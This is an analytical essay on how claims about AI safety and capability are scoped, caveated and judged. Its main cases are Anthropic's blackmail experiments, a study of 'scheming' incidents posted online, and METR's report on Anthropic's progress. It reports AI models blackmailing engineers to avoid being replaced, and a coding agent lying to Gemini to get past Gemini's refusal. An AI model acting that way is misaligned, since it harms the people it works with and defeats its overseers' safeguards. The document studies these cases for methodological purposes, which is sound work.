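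They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. The DeepSeek model's labels alone gave roughly 42%. On 231 papers that two people had also coded, the model missed about a quarter of class-level conclusions and rarely flagged one by mistake, so they corrected the estimate upwards. The two coders sometimes disagreed, and using only one coder's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. "About half" is a fair summary. The odds that an abstract draws such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

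Readers often can't narrow the claim again because papers leave out details of the test. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the test date, with medicine at 28% and coding at 5%. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that works through a problem at length before answering, which can change results considerably. Among papers on such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Only 1.2% of full papers reported every setting that applied to their main model. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI to get more of these details reported.

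The models were also often well behind the best ones available. The audit measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The strongest model in the median paper was 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers didn't give a test date, and for those the calculation assumes that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52. The audit is good evidence of a gap, but the headline figure of 10.45 could easily be too high.

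They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and published a long list of departures from the plan. They switched to the DeepSeek model partly because it was cheaper. The plan called for an independent third person to settle disagreements between the two coders, but a language model did this under the direction of one of them. The most serious departure was continuing despite low agreement between the coders on which model each paper mainly tested. Agreement was 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the plan was to stop if it was below 0.80. They had calculated it differently, got 0.896 and carried on. This affects the gap more than the 52.5%, because agreement on class-level conclusions was 0.760, above the minimum of 0.75.

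They also hypothesized that papers with negative conclusions about AI would use models further behind the best than papers with positive conclusions would, but they found no significant difference.

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. They don't know why researchers chose the models they did, and they don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Their coding treats a conclusion drawn from one weak model the same as one drawn from a broad set of leading models. Some of the 52.5% are therefore justified generalisations, but the share is unknown.

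The audit covers capability tests, so 52.5% is not an estimate for safety claims. Results from an old model usually make AI look less capable than it is, but they could make it look either more or less safe, since a newer model may refuse more reliably and also do more damage when it fails to refuse.

### A count read as a rate

A claim can also change meaning when a writer reports a count of cases as a frequency. In March 2026, the progressive American news site Common Dreams (2026) reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The figure came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, whose researchers had counted incidents that people posted on the social network X.

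For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used words that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last. To check the scoring, the researchers compared Claude's scores with two experts' judgements of 52 posts. Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

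The "five times" figure refers to the rise in the monthly count from 65 to 319. To know whether chatbots schemed more often, one would have to divide each count by the number of conversations and tasks in that month. Suppose people gave AI agents one million tasks in the first month and five million in the last. If agents misbehaved and users reported it at constant rates, the count would still rise fivefold.

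Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably track changes in models' tendency to scheme, and they had no figures for total use. More agents, heavier use or a change in what people report could all explain the rise. They found that posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so the whole increase is unlikely to come from people complaining more about AI in general. But this doesn't rule out growth in the use of agents, which can delete files or publish code and so give people more dramatic things to post about. Several popular agent tools came out during those months, including OpenClaw in November.

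The meaning of "scheming" widened too. The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. It counted "scheming-related" incidents, which had to be covert or conflict with those wishes, but not necessarily both. Common Dreams reported them as nearly 700 incidents of scheming. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that counted. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. The researchers also note that an agent that deletes a database may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

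The study is much better evidence that such things happen at all. In one case, a coding agent asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video. Gemini refused, so the agent falsely said the task was to help people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. If the transcript of the exchange is genuine, this one case is enough to show that an agent can do this outside a laboratory. Showing that a model can do something takes far less evidence than showing that it usually does. The same applies to laboratory demonstrations such as the well-known blackmail experiments.

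### Saying how far a result should generalise

Psychologists have had a similar problem for longer, since many of their studies test a few dozen students and draw conclusions about people. In *Generic Language in Scientific Communication*, DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% contained at least one generic statement of results, such as a claim about what "introverts" need that doesn't specify how many or which ones. Such statements were about as common in articles with small samples as in those with large samples. In further experiments, readers judged generic results more important and more generalisable than the same results in more specific language.

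Generic statements are also hard to refute. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three. Similarly, someone who says that language models refuse harmful requests can dismiss DeepSeek R1 as an exception, because it is unclear how many exceptions would make the claim false.

*Constraints on Generality* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposed that every empirical paper state which populations its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. The statement would cover the participants, materials, procedure and historical period, and identify which details the authors think matter and which they have no reason to think matter.

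One objection is that science has to generalise. People who decide whether to release or regulate a model need to know how it will behave in future, not just how one version of M answered 40 particular requests, especially if its developer replaces that version within months. If researchers say nothing about future behaviour, readers who know less about the test have to guess. Too much caution can also hide a real danger, if each alarming result is treated as a fact about only one version.

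This is a good reason to generalise, but researchers still need to state their premises. Desai and colleagues support their broad claims about AI benchmarks with 53 models from 31 families. To check whether the results would last, they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, and the main findings held in both groups. This is the kind of evidence that the last two rows of the table require. A researcher who can't test that many models can still state the wider claim as a prediction and give reasons for it.

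M's tester could write, "We tested one version of M in English, with single messages and no tools, on four topics. We expect a similar refusal rate for other wordings on these topics. We don't know whether it would hold for other topics or longer conversations, and we expect it to be lower for deliberate attacks." Other researchers would then know what would count against the result. If a second tester used new wordings on the same four topics and M refused only 60% of them, that would count against the claim. A 60% refusal rate in Welsh would not, because the first test was only in English.

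## Caveats: what they change and whether readers use them

M's tester could add caveats that affect the claim "M refuses 95% of harmful requests" in different ways. "We tested only four topics, in English" narrows its scope. The claim may still be right about those topics, but readers learn not to apply it elsewhere. "The ten requests on each topic were rewordings of one another" lowers confidence in the claim without changing its scope. If the rewordings are as strongly correlated as assumed earlier, the true refusal rate could be as low as 59%.

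Other caveats remove the reason to believe the claim. Suppose M's developer had trained it on these same 40 requests. M might still refuse harmful requests in general, but the score would no longer be evidence of that, because a model that had only memorised 40 refusals would score just as well. A grader that counts every reply containing "sorry" as a refusal would be equally damaging. Writers sometimes list such problems as minor limitations, even though they leave the claim with no support.

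The same fact can invalidate one claim and be irrelevant to another. For example, even if M was trained on the test, the claim "M refused 38 of these 40 requests" is still true. A writer therefore can't sort caveats without first settling which claim each one applies to.

### Which caveats belong beside the headline

A headline has room for only one or two of the twenty caveats a paper may have. A simple test is whether learning the caveat would change what a reader does in response to the headline. If it would, the caveat belongs in the same sentence as the result or in the next one. Decision theorists apply the same test to information, which they consider valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision.

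Suppose a company wants to use M to answer customers' questions and will accept a model that complies with up to 10% of harmful requests. The headline implies a failure rate of 5%, so the company would go ahead.

| Caveat | What the company would do | Where the caveat belongs |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 38 refusals was borderline | Go ahead, since counting it as a failure gives 7.5% | In the body of the paper |
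| The requests were ten rewordings on each topic | Test more first, since the failure rate could be as high as 41% | Beside the headline |
| The requests covered four topics | Check whether its customers might ask about others | Beside the headline |
| All the requests were single messages in English | Test M in long conversations and its customers' other languages | Beside the headline |
| M's developer had trained it on these requests | Ignore the score | Nowhere, because the headline has to go |

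If the last caveat doesn't apply, the tester could write, "M refused 38 of 40 harmful requests, all rewordings of requests on four topics, each sent as a single message in English." This is longer than the original headline but is still one sentence.

Almost any caveat would matter to somebody, so the decisions to consider are the ones readers most often use a headline to make. For example, people mostly read a refusal rate in a system card to judge whether a model is safe to release or use. Many readers make no decision and only form an impression. For them, a reasonable substitute is to ask whether they would still repeat the headline in the same words after learning of the caveat.

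### The blackmail experiments

The best-known dispute over caveats in AI safety concerns two blackmail experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. People often run them together.

The first appeared in May, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the set-up. Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values. Anthropic added that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones,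 such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The second experiment, in June, covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Fortune (2025) reported that models sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals ethically. Leading models blackmailed in 65% to 96% of runs in one version of the test, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic cautioned that the scenarios were simulated, that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, and that it had set up the tests to force a choice.

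Press accounts kept only some of this. VentureBeat wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", which goes beyond a count of what they did. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the first experiment alongside Anthropic's decision to class Opus 4 as Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, but explained that the rating was largely about nuclear and biological weapons rather than the experiment. The broadest reading came later, in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, where Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that all the models had broken into systems they had no permission to use.

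The forced choice clearly deserves prominence because knowing about it could change a reader's decision. Someone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to company email would probably refuse after hearing "AI blackmails people up to 96% of the time". The same person might instead limit what the agent can send without approval if they knew that the scenario combined a threat of replacement, a compromising secret and few other ways out. The headline "Cornered in a staged test, Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs" would have been accurate and still alarming.

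### What the criticisms of the experiments affect

In 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the study irresponsible. He told Fox Business that its researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to produce blackmail, that the set-up made blackmail "really the only logical result", and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming. He also said a year later nobody had seen this behaviour outside a laboratory.

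If Sacks is right about the 200 revisions, the claim that Opus 4 will blackmail someone in some circumstances would still hold, because one well-documented case is enough, however long it took to find. The 96% rate for this scenario would also hold, as long as the researchers measured it on fresh runs of the finished version. But the revisions would invalidate any claim about how often threatened models resort to blackmail in general. If a model blackmailed in 96% of runs of one scenario and never in 199 others, its average over all 200 would be about 0.5%. Readers would need the results from the discarded versions to know how unusual the final scenario was. Blackmail also appeared in other developers' models, which is some evidence that the result isn't just a product of the revisions, since a prompt tuned on one company's model need not work on another's.

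The model could have let the replacement go ahead, so the objection that blackmail was the only logical result is wrong as stated. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's follow-up from May 2026, reports that newer Claude models always avoid blackmail in this evaluation. A weaker version of the objection is correct, because blackmail was one of very few ways left for the model to protect its goals. Anthropic conceded this from the start, and it limits how far the result applies without changing the result.

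Whether the models were scheming depends on what caused the behaviour. Nothing in the instruction that Willison and eWeek quoted told Opus 4 to blackmail anyone. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Sacks some support in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer version of the follow-up. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and then behaves as it has learned from science fiction to expect an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test that tempts a model to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour.

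The possibility that the agent was acting out a story makes the experiments weaker evidence that models want to survive. It matters less to a company that uses an agent, because an engineer who receives a blackmail email has the same problem either way.

If Sacks is right about the lack of real cases, that lack is evidence about how often agents do this in ordinary use, which the experiments didn't measure. It counts against reading 96% as a forecast.

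Sacks also accused the researchers of chasing headlines, and a remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team partly supports this. The team member told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the experiment was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (reposted in Willison, 2026). Wanting attention for a result doesn't make it false, but caveats need to be especially prominent when an experiment is designed for policymakers, since few of them will read the methods.

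### A zero that also needs caveats

The reassuring headline result of Anthropic's follow-up is that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation. The table adds a fact from Kutasov and colleagues that changes what some of the scores mean.

| Model | Blackmail rate | Trained on similar scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Up to 96% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Near zero | Yes |
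| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zero | Yes |
| Later Claude models, up to May 2026 | Zero | No |

Given the last column, a low score for Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 is weak evidence of general good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found in experiments that training on scenarios like the test lowered the blackmail rate without improving behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to reduce it. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

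The later zeros are better evidence because they followed changes that Anthropic had reason to expect would carry over to new situations. In one experiment, a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as a set 28 times as large made up of near-copies of the test. Even so, models trained after June 2025 may have been trained on descriptions of the blackmail scenario and may recognise it. To prevent this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose initial training on text came before Anthropic published the study. Anthropic says that its auditing methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

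### Whether readers use caveats

Writing caveats is wasted effort if readers ignore them. The best experiments on whether readers use caveats come from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned readers to different versions of the same abstract.

Boutron and colleagues (2014) ran a trial to test the effect of spin, meaning wording that makes a result look better than it is. They gave cancer researchers abstracts of clinical trials with or without spin. According to the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, readers of the versions with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35), even though they thought the trial described was less rigorous. They were also more interested in reading the full paper.

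Adding a caveat had less effect. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) took 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment and wrote a one- or two-sentence limitations section for each. They asked 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with the section and half without. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it. The interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.7, which rules out the one-point drop the trial was designed to detect, but not a smaller one.

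Rewording the main claim may well affect readers while adding a caveat doesn't, and Yavchitz and colleagues point out that they left each abstract's conclusion unchanged. But the two trials don't establish this. Readers in both trials rated how much the treatment benefits patients. Rewording changed the ratings by about 0.7 points and caveats by about 0.1, but two trials this imprecise could easily differ that much by chance. The readers in the second trial were also unusually expert. All had published clinical trials, more than half had worked on a systematic review, and they had little confidence in the results even without the caveats. People who read about AI in a newspaper may have more to learn from a limitations section, or may be more likely to skip it.

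Many people now read chatbot summaries, which can omit caveats from the original text. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was in the present tense, applied to a whole category without a quantity, or recommended an action. By this standard, changing "M refused 38 of 40 requests" to "M refuses harmful requests" turns a narrow conclusion into a broad one.

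The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion. For the last column, the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that stressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

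Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. In a separate comparison using full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those human experts wrote for the same readers.

A change of tense is a small fault, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones could be much better or worse. Still, the most common change was that models turned statements with quantities into statements without them, which is a warning for anyone reporting a small study. A summary should be more likely to keep "38 of 40" if it appears in the main sentence rather than in a limitations section, but it can still drop it.

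### Stock caveats and underclaiming

Some caveats, such as "our results may not generalise" and "more research is needed", are true of almost any paper, so readers can't use them to judge a particular one. A reader who learns that M's results may not generalise can't tell whether to worry about using M in Welsh, having long conversations with it or switching to next month's version. These caveats mostly protect the writer, who can point to them later if something goes wrong.

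A useful caveat gives the likely direction of the error and, if possible, its size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Beside the figure, it explains that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and readers can treat it as an upper limit.

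OpenAI and Anthropic also gave specific caveats in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI warned that the results were not an exact comparison because the companies had different access to each other's models and knew their own far better. This is a reason to ignore small gaps between the two companies' models, but not to ignore a serious failure in either company's models. OpenAI also noted that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. Anyone choosing a model for research would want to know that this was partly why they made few errors.

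Writers can also be too cautious. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, who later contributed to Anthropic's blackmail follow-up, criticised researchers who play down what language models can do, often to counter hype. Some cite the failures of older models as if they applied to the latest ones. Bowman argued that such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

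The blackmail scenario was artificial, but it exposed a real gap in how Anthropic trained its models, so dismissing the result as contrived would have been a mistake. Anthropic treated it as a sign of a wider failure and looked for the cause. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so it had not prepared them to act as agents. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training exercises, misbehaviour in the staged scenarios fell faster.

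### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's progress

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported on how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic had let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff for about 11 weeks. METR's headline result was that the models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The report was "peppered with caveats", as Chan and Huamani put it in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, and most of the caveats were specific enough to use.

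The caveat "well-specified" limits the claim to tasks that software or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reported two ranges that METR gave to show its uncertainty. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range for the underlying speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3. The wider range is sensible because the narrower one can't account for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress or that growth before October 2025 was unusually slow.

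In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR was harsher about this number. Infobae reported that METR considered it very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Given this caveat, readers have almost no reason to rely on the number to judge how fast Anthropic is progressing.

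METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the most prominent caveat. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

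The redactions should make outsiders less confident in METR's conclusion, because they have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see. METR's own reasons for the conclusion aren't weakened, since its researchers saw that evidence, though METR itself was unsure how to interpret much of it. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

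Coverage of the report kept some of these caveats and dropped others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was alarmed by the report and took it as a sign that AI might soon improve itself with little human help (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement"). He included the range from 1.3 to 3 and mentioned the redactions, but his summary of the main conclusion said that "capabilities" were advancing twice as fast, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. Infobae's headline also left out this limit, though the article included it. The omission matters because someone deciding how urgently to regulate AI would want to know whether the doubling extends to open-ended research.

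More evidence can also make a caveat unnecessary. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an earlier risk assessment in which broader analysis and deeper access let METR state a limit on risk without the caveats previous projects had needed.

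## Verdicts: supported, qualified, refuted, unsupported and inconclusive

Researchers can add caveats to a claim when they publish it, but a verdict requires somebody to check the claim afterwards, for example by repeating the test, regrading the replies or reviewing the argument. AI safety has no agreed scale for reporting the results of such checks, and organisations that grade claims one by one, as METR has done, choose their own terms. People call a claim "debunked" when it is false, when its evidence was bad or when it holds less widely than they had thought, but each of these should change a reader's beliefs differently. The five verdicts below distinguish these cases.

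| Verdict | What the check found | What a reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The claim stands at the scope first stated | Go on using the claim as worded |
| Qualified | The claim holds within a narrower scope, or with less strength, than first stated | Use the narrower or weaker version |
| Refuted | Good evidence within the claim's stated scope shows it to be false | Stop believing the claim |
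| Unsupported | The evidence or reasoning offered does not carry the claim, which may still be true | Ignore the original evidence and treat the question as open |
| Inconclusive | The check was too weak to tell whether the claim is true | Believe what the original evidence justified, and wait for a better check |

"Unsupported" is a judgement about the original evidence, while "inconclusive" is about the check. After an inconclusive check, a claim keeps whatever support it had before. An unsupported claim has lost that support but may still be true. For example, the conclusion Meta drew from its poorly elicited cyberattack tests was unsupported but probably right.

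Each verdict applies to one claim, not to a whole study. For example, Cisco's results support the claim that DeepSeek R1 failed under attack on the prompts Cisco tested, but Cisco's suggestion that cheap training caused the failures is unsupported.

### Exceptions, counter-evidence and bad evidence

Philosophers worked out most of these distinctions decades ago. Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) divides an ordinary argument into six parts, and *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) goes through his main example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. His birthplace is the datum. The warrant, which links the datum to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British, and its backing is the nationality law of the time. Because the warrant has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier, such as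 "presumably", and what Toulmin called a rebuttal, which lists the exceptions. Harry's parents might have been foreigners, or he might have become an American.

The headline "M refuses 95% of harmful requests" has neither a qualifier, such as "presumably", nor a rebuttal, such as "unless the requests are in another language". If someone finds such an exception only when checking the headline, the verdict is "qualified".

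Toulmin also distinguished ruling out an exception from providing a datum. Learning that Harry's parents were not foreigners wouldn't show that he was British, but it would strengthen an existing presumption that he was. Similarly, a good result in Welsh would make M's tester more confident, but it wouldn't be a new measurement of how M behaves in English.

Toulmin's scheme has no separate place for the discovery that a datum or warrant was bad. The philosopher John Pollock provided one. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, considers someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Seeing a black swan in Australia shows that the conclusion is false, although the earlier observations were perfectly accurate. Pollock called this a rebutting defeater. (The word is unlucky, since Toulmin's "rebuttal" means an exception.)

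Now suppose that the news about black swans comes from Herbert, an ornithologist, and that Simon, a reliable acquaintance, says Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes a reason to think that some swans are not white, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert could still be right by luck. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. A defeater of this kind leaves a claim unsupported, whereas a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

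Defeaters can be defeated, so a verdict of "unsupported" can be lifted. If Simon turned out to know nothing about Herbert, for example, Herbert's word would count again. Pollock also thinks that if two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, one should believe neither. For the same reason, if two equally good checks of a safety claim contradict each other and nobody can explain why, the verdict should be "inconclusive".

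Philosophers still disagree about how undercutting defeaters work. Scott Sturgeon, whose objections are the subject of *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), holds that they work only in combination with a person's beliefs about what the original belief was based on. For example, a faulty automatic grader undermines M's 95% for readers who rely on that grader's count, but not for a team that has read all 40 replies itself.

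### How auditors choose an opinion

Auditors of company accounts also choose between verdicts, and they follow a written international standard, ISA 705. Under the edition from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator (*ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*), the choice depends on whether a problem is material, whether it is pervasive, and whether the auditor could get enough evidence. A problem is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular items, if it is confined but affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns information readers need to understand them. The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*, keeps this definition of pervasive.

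| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A company that valued its unsold stock by the wrong method would get a qualified opinion, because the rest of its accounts are sound. A group that left a subsidiary out of its accounts could get an adverse opinion, because including it would change many of the figures. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any opinion.

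When a claim seems to fit both "refuted" and "qualified", the verdict should depend on how pervasive the failure is, as it would for an auditor. If someone claims that M refuses harmful requests in every language and M fails in Welsh, the claim is strictly false but holds in a narrower scope. If M does well in 30 languages and badly in Welsh, "qualified" is more informative. If M does well only in English, or if most of its users write in Welsh, the failure affects a substantial part of what was claimed, and the verdict should be "refuted".

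The analogy with accounting fails in other respects. Auditors use "qualified" both for a known error and for a gap in the evidence that might hide one. They signal the difference only in the wording, with "except for the effects" for a known error and "except for the possible effects" for a gap. A reader of safety claims needs to know at once whether M failed in Welsh or nobody tested it in Welsh, so on the scale used here, a gap in the evidence never makes a claim "qualified". If nobody tested M in Welsh, the claim about Welsh is "unsupported".

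An auditor's opinion also covers the accounts as a whole. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion generally can't say in the same report that one item was fine, because readers might trust the rest because of it. But a system card contains dozens of claims about different matters, and a false claim about cyberattacks doesn't make a claim about refusals false. Checkers should therefore judge each claim separately.

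Accounts also have to follow a set framework, and a misstatement is a departure from its requirements. No comparable framework defines a harmful request or a refusal, so two honest checkers can disagree about M because they define "refusal" differently, without either misapplying a rule.

Auditors have some power when a company withholds evidence. They must ask its managers to remove the restriction, report a refusal to the people who oversee the managers, and in serious cases withdraw from the audit if they can. Outside researchers have no such power over an AI developer.

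The auditors' rules on wording are worth copying. A qualified opinion must use the phrase "except for", because the standard rules out phrases such as "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. The auditor must also quantify the error where possible. An auditor who finds one fatal problem must also list the others.

### Four follow-ups to the 40 requests

Suppose M's tester has narrowed the headline to "M refuses about 95% of requests on these four topics", and other people then check it. The table shows what they might find, using the Wilson interval from earlier.

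| Check | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 new wordings in English | 120 refused | 53% to 67% | Refuted |
| 200 new wordings in English, and the same 200 in Welsh | 184 refused in English, 80 in Welsh | 87% to 95% in English, 33% to 47% in Welsh | Qualified if the claim covered all languages, supported if it covered only English |
| A review of the original grading | The grader had counted some evasive but harmful answers as refusals | None | Unsupported until someone regrades the replies |
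| Ten new requests in English | 8 refused | 49% to 94% | Inconclusive |

Interpreting these intervals requires deciding how far below 95% a rate can fall before the claim is wrong. The original result of 38 out of 40 gave an interval of 83% to 99%, so the first test could not distinguish a model that refuses 95% of requests from one that refuses 85%. A reasonable threshold is therefore 83%. An interval entirely above 83% supports the claim, one entirely below it refutes the claim, and one that spans it is inconclusive. The earlier correction for related wordings isn't needed here because the claim is now about these four topics rather than harmful topics in general.

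With 120 refusals out of 200, the whole interval is below 83%. The follow-up used new wordings on the same topics and in the same language, so the original tester can't say that it fell outside the claim's scope. The wider headline about "harmful requests" is now unsupported rather than refuted. Its only evidence came from these four topics, but the follow-up doesn't prove it false, because M might refuse 60% of requests on these topics and 99% on all others.

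When M refuses 184 of 200 requests in English and 80 of 200 in Welsh, the right verdict depends on what the tester wrote. If the claim was explicitly about English, the Welsh result is a new finding about M, not a criticism of the tester. If the claim covered all languages and M fails only in Welsh, a checker could write, "Qualified. M refuses about 92% of these requests, except in Welsh, where it refuses about 40%." If the tester didn't mention language, readers probably assumed the claim covered every language M is sold for, and it seems fairest to judge it that way.

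The faulty grader is a case of undercutting. An evasive harmful answer might begin with an apology and then describe most of a synthesis route "for context". The count of 38 is certainly too high, but nobody knows by how much. If the grader misjudged one reply, the true count is 37, or 92.5%, and the claim is still roughly right. If it misjudged 15, the count is 23, or 57.5%. Anyone who concludes from this that M is unsafe makes the same kind of mistake as the original tester, who also relied on replies that nobody had graded properly. This verdict is also the easiest to resolve, since somebody only has to read 40 replies.

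Eight refusals out of ten should leave readers believing roughly what they believed before about M, because the interval runs from far below the 83% line to well above it. The upper end of the interval, 94%, is slightly below 95%, but a model that refuses 95% of requests would still refuse eight or fewer out of ten about 9% of the time. A model that refuses only 60% would refuse eight or more about 17% of the time, so neither outcome would be a great surprise.

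### When a follow-up finds no significant effect

A follow-up result that is not statistically significant does not by itself refute a claim, though people often treat it as a refutation. As Lakens explains in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a non-significant result means that the data don't rule out an effect of zero, but they may not rule out a large effect either.

It would be the same mistake, in the other direction, to say that the follow-up confirmed the original result because it "found no significant difference". M refused 38 of the original 40 requests and eight of the ten new ones. This difference isn't significant, because new requests would come out at least this badly about 17% of the time if M's behaviour had not changed. But even if M now refused only 80% of requests, a test with ten requests would detect the drop less than a third of the time.

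*Small telescopes* (2015), by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, proposes a way to tell an uninformative follow-up from a real contradiction. In its analogy, an astronomer reports a new planet after using a small telescope, and a second astronomer looks with a larger one and sees nothing. The planet may exist, but the first astronomer can't have seen it, because anything visible through the small telescope should be visible through the large one.

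Applying this to a study means calculating the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. The original researchers could not claim much hope of detecting a smaller effect. If the follow-up can rule out effects of that size or larger, it contradicts the original finding. Otherwise, it is inconclusive.

Lakens works through one of Simonsohn's cases, a psychology experiment from 2006 with 30 people in each group. The reported effect was 0.53 standard deviations, which was barely significant. A study that small had a 33% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. One replication, with 47 people in total, found no significant effect, but it was inconclusive because its interval included both zero and 0.40. A much larger replication also found no significant effect, but its interval excluded 0.40, so it was evidence against the original result.

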